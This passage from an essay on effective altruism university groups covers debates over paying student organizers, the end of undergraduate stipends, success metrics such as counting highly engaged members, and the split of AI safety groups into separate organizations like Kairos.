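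Another organizer had the opposite experience. Before getting funding, they enjoyed organizing but felt guilty about the time it took. Once funded, they at least doubled their hours, kept to deadlines and felt responsible for the group. They also disagreed that paying organizers was odd, noting that environmental groups, some larger Christian groups and probably some computing clubs on their campus paid students or interns. Still, they thought the foundation could pay somewhat less and get the same results.

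Readers who found it odd to pay student organizers also gave examples. The commenter from Haverford knew of only one paid group there, an environmental committee that worked with college offices and had its own donor. A commenter familiar with British universities said that student unions there fund clubs' activities, but the students who run the clubs are volunteers. Someone compared organizers to university chaplains, and another reader replied that chaplains don't earn more than the market rate and often need a three-year degree first, so few people would take the job for the money.

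One commenter thought that high pay would attract people who don't care about the mission to student groups. The position becomes more attractive to them the further its pay rises above that of other campus jobs. Companies deal with this by measuring performance and firing people, but a student club can do neither very well. Somebody replied that Columbia's group didn't pay its officers. Students applied to the foundation themselves and were interviewed, so a mercenary would have to join, learn about the fellowship and get past the interviewer. Bergal reported in 2022 that the foundation had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. The evaluation did screen some people out, but Zabel had listed the same risk and admitted that the foundation had limited capacity for vetting and that organizers' results were hard to measure.

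Funding could also affect what sincere organizers believe. A commenter argued that organizers who expect more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general will tend to promote AI safety more. Because saying things they don't believe is uncomfortable, they may gradually come to believe them without noticing, for reasons unrelated to the arguments. If many of the movement's full-time staff began as paid organizers, this bias could accumulate. The commenter guessed that larger sums make the problem worse, and would rather underpay organizers than overpay them.

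Nobody in the thread showed that pay had changed what organizers thought. The foundation was willing to fund EA groups that focused mainly on present-day causes, but the money came from its longtermist budget, so organizers could easily guess what it hoped for. Banerjee is a poor example of the effect, since he lost confidence that AI safety should take priority while he was receiving the money. But as the commenter pointed out, anyone who defends high pay because it changes what organizers do should take seriously that it might also change what they think.

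### The end of undergraduate stipends

In December 2024, sixteen months after Banerjee's post, Rose published something close to the survey results Banerjee had asked for, a summary of what organizers had told Open Philanthropy in its surveys. Organizers reported that stipends had, on average, increased their motivation, hours and effectiveness, and some said they wouldn't have organized at all without one. Rose described the effect as substantive but "not enormous", and gave no figures. Organizers also said that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them.

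Recipients have some reason to tell a funder that its money helped, but their reports are still better evidence than Banerjee's guess about his fellow organizers. They suggest he was wrong about the typical organizer's effort but right about how the money looked. By Banerjee's own rule, the foundation should have cut the rate to around $15, but it went further and stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants after December 2024. Rose noted that such pay was fairly unusual in other fields and said that students who already had to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't also have to defend their stipends. The foundation kept paying graduate students, whose time Rose thought was worth more and whose pay seemed less strange.

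Habryka, who runs the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected that a funder wastes money if it makes less effective grants to look frugal. He also thought organizers would now find it harder to explain why a movement built on cost-effectiveness had given up something it considered cost-effective. Others replied that reputation is part of cost-effectiveness, especially for a group whose main job is to attract people. That reply seems right to me only if the stipends put students off, and the surveys recorded organizers' impressions of other students rather than those students' own views.

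CEA had already moved in the same direction. New organizers in its fall 2022 program had rated stipends, mentoring and a resource guide as the three most valuable things it offered. But in its *Retrospective* on that round, CEA wondered whether the people who valued the money were the ones it was most excited about, and whether to pay only those who asked or were in need. By the time McCurdy replied to Banerjee, organizers had to opt in to receive a stipend, and CEA held back part of it until they had done the work. In late 2023, CEA suspended guaranteed stipends for new groups because it believed the money could be better spent elsewhere.

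When CEA took over the foundation's EA groups, it didn't restore pay for part-time organizers. CEA said it lacked the capacity to set up a system, saw the drawbacks Rose had described, and was still exploring the idea. An organizer who ran a group alone replied that a part-time grant had been "a game changer", because she couldn't have combined studying, a job and the group. She feared only well-off students would be able to organize. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56 percent of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. That is about as much time as many funded organizers spent on their groups.

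Commenting on Rose's announcement, Jason proposed an exception similar to Banerjee's first remedy. Students in financial need could receive up to their university's usual student wage, and could show need through their financial aid or by giving up a campus job. In 2023, McCurdy had sympathized with paying by need but said need was hard to track. Jason's test would be imperfect, but universities already collect much of the information it needs.

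The foundation closed its remaining program for university groups on 22 July 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*. It now refers EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that started inside CEA. Kairos offers AI safety groups mentoring, an initial $500, and a budget for expenses such as meals and rooms, according to its *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Only selected graduate students can get a stipend for their time.

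## How groups measure success, and whether AI safety needs its own groups

Banerjee says little about how groups measure success, except that he felt he had failed when his retreat convinced nobody. The complaint about metrics comes mainly from *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a 2022 forum post that he reread when he began to have doubts, and from a comment under his post.

### Counting highly engaged members

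The 2022 post says its author had known about EA for years before starting university, but that the local group put them off. The group offered newcomers a walk with a committee member who would tell them about EA and give them career advice, which seemed like trying too hard. The post also objects to organizers who introduced people to EA by reading from a script or logged students' conversations in a contact database without asking. One organizer admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them.

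Banerjee thought that groups put too much weight on the number of highly engaged members, people for whom EA shapes major decisions such as career. Banerjee applied Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. A group that teaches and argues well will probably end up with some committed members, so their number is a fair sign of a good group as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Once organizers try, they can find ways to raise it that have little to do with teaching or arguing. Banerjee believed that the movement's strategists wanted good reasoning as well as growth, but new organizers heard only that a good year ends with more highly engaged members.

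Two invented students show how this might work. Alice has argued with communists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and she doesn't assume an argument is right because she can't answer it immediately. At the first session of the introductory course, she disputes some of the assumptions. The facilitators thank her but ignore her objections. Bob has arrived at university without much direction and would like someone to provide it. He finds the arguments thrilling and hopes they are right, but he doesn't know how he would tell if they were wrong.

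Suppose Bob needs five hours of an organizer's time to become highly engaged, and Alice needs twenty. In twenty hours, the organizer can add either four people like Bob or one like Alice to the group's count of highly engaged members. If Alice would do more than four times as much good as Bob, choosing the Bobs raises the count more but does less good overall. The author expected this effect to compound, because the Bobs would later run groups and recruit in the same way. The movement's leaders had also said they needed people who could set priorities, manage or work in government more than they needed technical AI experts, and the author suspected that people with some of these talents took longer to convince.

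The author calls this model speculative, and most of the evidence for it comes from a handful of friends. One of them had roughly Alice's experience on a real course. Another does a job that 80,000 Hours recommends but never joined, because she felt she couldn't join only partway. These cases don't show how many such people groups lose, and the groups would struggle to find out, since people who walk out of an introductory talk seldom explain why. Banerjee's own history fits the model fairly well, since he counted as a success in the same months when he now thinks he reasoned badly.

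The author didn't want groups to abandon the count. In AI safety, one person who works on the problem may be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely think it sounds important. In government, a hundred civil servants who have seriously considered the ideas and know whom to call might be better than one committed recruit. But a group can point to the recruit much more easily than to the civil servants.

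Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, made a similar point in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. People want their local group to succeed, he wrote, and new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought deeply about the most pressing problems and reached their own conclusions. He had felt social pressure himself, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI, and he worried that he would hold very different views if he had ended up in a different social circle. He also understood why people who expect the world to end soon exert this pressure, since they see anyone who disagrees as useless at best.

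CEA's measures had some of the same weakness. In a review of its summer, CEA (2023) said it was recording whether people had interviewed with or worked full time for an EA organization, taken career advice from 80,000 Hours, or pledged to give away part of their income. Early data suggested the pledges and advice calls alone justified the cost of its programs. But CEA found it hard to tell what people would have done otherwise, and said it mainly tracked other things. It hoped student groups would also spread good habits of reasoning, but none of the outcomes it named would show whether they had.

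A group could measure students' reasoning by presenting them with counterarguments at the end of a course, as CEA's interviewers did with organizers, and counting how many could answer. Organizers might teach to that test too, but a student who has memorized the objections to AI safety is still better off than one who has only learned to agree.

### Is it wrong for AI to dominate?

One commenter under Banerjee's post asked whether it was bad for AI to be the dominant cause in EA. The commenter argued that if there are strong arguments that people can do by far the most good in AI, it should get far more money and attention than other causes. The commenter didn't claim that this was the case, only that the right degree of dominance depends on the arguments about each cause. Readers' agree and disagree votes were evenly split, which puzzled the commenter.

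One person replied that people in EA define "good" differently, and that no argument in this area is conclusive enough to exclude other causes. Another replied that the comment had missed Banerjee's main criticism, which is that groups present themselves as devoted to a question and promise to help students find their own answers, but steer them heavily toward approved ones. This person thought the criticism was compatible with spending most of the movement's resources on AI, and that a funder could even concentrate on AI groups, as long as those groups didn't present themselves as something broader.

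Both sides can be right. A medical charity may have excellent reasons to spend all its money on malaria and still mislead volunteers by inviting them to help choose a disease. But the commenter who defended AI's dominance also has a reason to care about steering. That defense depends on a strong case for prioritizing AI, and a movement that drives away the people most likely to find flaws in the case is less likely to notice if it is weak.

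### MacAskill's proposal and the objections

MacAskill's main suggestion was that AI safety had grown big enough to have its own movement. Global health and farm animal welfare had movements independent of EA, whereas AI safety had grown up largely inside EA and the neighboring rationalist community, which is devoted to better reasoning. With separate institutions for AI safety, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and offering several answers. MacAskill was very worried about AI and wanted more resources for AI safety. But he feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA", and he thought EA would still be needed if AI progress slowed, if AI safety stopped being neglected, or if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong in important ways.

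The commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality shared the fear but thought the remedy was backwards. They had come to AI safety through EA's principles, and thought that pushing such people's work out of EA would go against its purpose. A separate movement would also take money and time from EA recruitment, which they considered already short of both. They were happy for people with no interest in EA to build up AI safety on their own.

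Someone else proposed separate AI safety conferences, university groups and local meetups, which would overlap heavily with EA's at first and less over time. Another commenter worried that this would narrow the range of views in each community, since people with different priorities still met at the same events. The reply was that plenty of AI safety people would keep coming to EA conferences. That is probably true of professionals, but a freshman who joins only the AI safety group may seldom meet anyone who considered the same arguments and decided to work on malaria instead.

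One commenter questioned whether AI safety needed to be a movement, since global health mostly isn't one and doing without would be a straightforward way to avoid groupthink. Someone objected that global health outside EA has even bigger problems, but didn't name them. Another argument was that AI safety has more use for a movement than global health does. A donor can pay people outside the community to hand out bed nets, but work on existential risk needs people who care enough to figure out for themselves what to do. Another commenter warned that if organizers recruit for existential risk because recruits are more useful there, the community will fill up with people who prioritize it, whether or not it deserves priority. The same commenter suggested judging recruitment for each cause by what that cause lacks, so a group interested in global poverty might aim to produce donors.

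The discussion soon moved beyond Banerjee's post. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, September 2023) called the relationship an open question and cited MacAskill.

### Student groups as research teams

*University groups as impact-driven truth-seeking teams*, a post from March 2024, proposed a way to fix EA groups without moving AI safety out of them. A group would work like a scrappy research team trying to work out how to do the most good. Students would regularly debate which problem is most pressing, keep shared documents of arguments for and against each cause, and try to estimate in spreadsheets how many years of healthy life a project might save. They would research and present arguments themselves instead of being given conclusions to accept. They could still defer to others, as long as they knew they were doing it and had reasons to trust those people.

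The author thought much of the trouble in groups came from using the EA handbook as a course in choosing causes, when it introduces a movement and the causes that movement has already picked. Some promising students would come out of a research team with a cause that EA doesn't favor, or with no wish to call themselves effective altruists. The author was willing to accept that, because more people would be thinking well about how to improve the world.

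The author called the idea rough and untested, and admitted several possible drawbacks. It might put off students who don't enjoy mathematics, economics or philosophy. Few busy undergraduates, if any, might want to join a research team. And good reasoning could be overrated, if a world with many more effective altruists is better than one with many more people who are good at comparing causes.

One commenter liked the proposal and had heard of similar groups from EA's early days. But they pointed out that three weeks of the handbook already cover general principles and the reader's own views. They added that students can quickly lose interest in abstract debate about causes, and may come to treat EA as an intellectual exercise with no bearing on their careers. They suggested hands-on alternatives, such as an event where participants come up with new causes and research them briefly. Another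 commenter said that, in their experience, university groups measured success by how many people took part and paid less attention to how deeply people engaged or whether they stayed. A research team would do poorly on that measure even if it worked as intended.

### AI safety groups before and after the post

Students on some campuses had begun to separate AI safety from EA well before MacAskill suggested it. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a post from late 2022, one reading group of about 15 students had grown into two large organizations within three months. Their introductory course drew more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending. In mid-2023, *AI safety field building vs EA CB* argued for putting more effort into such groups than into EA community building. The author thought that where a university had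 both kinds of group, the AI safety group had more engagement and attracted more people with relevant skills. This argument is about the groups' results rather than their honesty with students, so it would apply even if nobody had complained about EA groups.

By September 2023, CEA had let a few AI safety groups into its mentoring program to see whether it could help them, and it was considering a separate track. It also knew that supporting such groups under its own name might cause branding problems. In its next annual review, CEA reported that it had piloted the separate program in response to demand, hired people to run it, and then spun it off as Kairos. CEA wanted to stay focused on "principles-first" groups, which are built around EA's general ideas rather than a single cause. Kairos accepted 35 organizers from 31 groups in the first round it ran independently.

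This is close to what MacAskill had proposed, and McCurdy had written under Banerjee's post that she found many of MacAskill's points persuasive. But CEA cited demand and its own focus as the reasons, and didn't credit either the post or the comment. Open Philanthropy likewise said it transferred AI safety group funding to Kairos in 2025 because it generally wanted to hand off small grant programs and a suitable organization now existed.

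Kairos (2026) has since announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and said that its fellowship for group organizers had grown from 15 people a semester to over 100. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. With funding from Kairos, they look for students who could start groups at the others. In a short call, they screen candidates for commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. CEA's interviewers asked for the best arguments against the mission, but Chin and Rodskog don't mention doing so.

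### What AI safety groups count

These groups measure success largely by careers. Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs. It used an AI agent to search for former participants and then checked each one by hand. Kairos believes a large share of them got there mainly because of its programs, based partly on before-and-after surveys and partly on the fact that many had no contact with other AI safety programs. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026), a student group's report on its academic year, opens by reporting that more than 15 members were placed in AI safety roles, including paid fellowships.

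Placements are a better measure than highly engaged members, because getting people into such jobs is what these organizations set out to do. But a job is only a rough sign of useful work, and Kairos gives no figure for students who looked into AI safety carefully and chose something else. The risks to students have also grown. Kairos used to think that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact and now puts it at five to nine months. It attributes this mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led more people to make very risky moves such as dropping out of university. If a student does that because of an argument they poorly understand, the mistake will harm them much more than spending a year running a college club would.

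Kairos is more open about its record-keeping than the organizers in the 2022 post. It is piloting a shared database of program participants and job applicants, and it promises that people can always see everything on their profiles, add to it or opt out. If the database works as described, it resolves the objection to secret record-keeping, though students who dislike being tracked at all will still dislike it.

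### Presentation and pressure

Separate groups largely answer the complaint about presentation. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the syllabus of MIT's student group, covers evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their developers didn't intend, the harm this might cause, and technical and political responses, so nobody would mistake it for a neutral comparison of the world's problems. The groups' role in students' career choices is less clear. The Georgia Tech group plans to spend more of its course on strategy and the case for AI safety and less on technical papers, and it values one-to-one conversations partly because people rarely change their career plans after only reading blogs and hearing talks. A student who signed up to learn how AI works may not expect that. Separation alone also won't make the remaining EA group more open, because its organizers would still have to stop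 steering students.

Separate AI safety groups may not resolve the complaint about pressure. An organizer in touch with both kinds of group commented under Banerjee's post that two communities could work on much the same things and have opposite cultures. In one, everybody treats the importance of AI safety as self-evident and discourages certain questions. In the other, many people have tentatively concluded that AI safety is pressing, and they can openly discuss the assumptions behind that conclusion and the group's own social dynamics. If that is right, a new name won't reduce the pressure by itself. A separate group might help a little, because a student who decides against AI safety can leave it without feeling unwelcome among people who want to do good. It might also make the pressure worse, because the students who stay will agree with one another even more.

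AI safety groups use many of the same methods as EA groups. MAIA and Harvard's group run weekend retreats every semester, and Kairos considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to start working on it full time. The Georgia Tech group advises others to concentrate organizers' time on a few highly motivated people, much as Banerjee did after his Arete course. But it also looks for people who revise their views when the evidence changes and who know what they are unsure of, which Banerjee didn't report doing. It notes that almost everyone likely to stay in the field showed an interest early, so who stays may depend more on self-selection than on persuasion.

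In the blog post *Are we cooked?*, Carnegie Mellon student edwardf8 (2026) describes an experience at one of the MIT and Harvard workshops quite like Banerjee's retreat. The student reports talking and thinking about AI almost nonstop from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day. Other participants questioned the student's plan to go into academia because very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. The student felt strangely alone for days afterward and learned that other workshop participants feel the same.

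But the student enjoyed the workshop, and had written down their views on the flight there to compare with what they thought on the way home. They had become more open to working at a leading AI company and took the possibility of rapid change more seriously. They still wanted to go to graduate school, favored strict regulation, and doubted that AI would take over research. Writing down one's views beforehand is an easy precaution that any retreat could ask of its participants. This student, though, described themselves as stubborn and opinionated, and a shyer one might have come home with a different set of beliefs.
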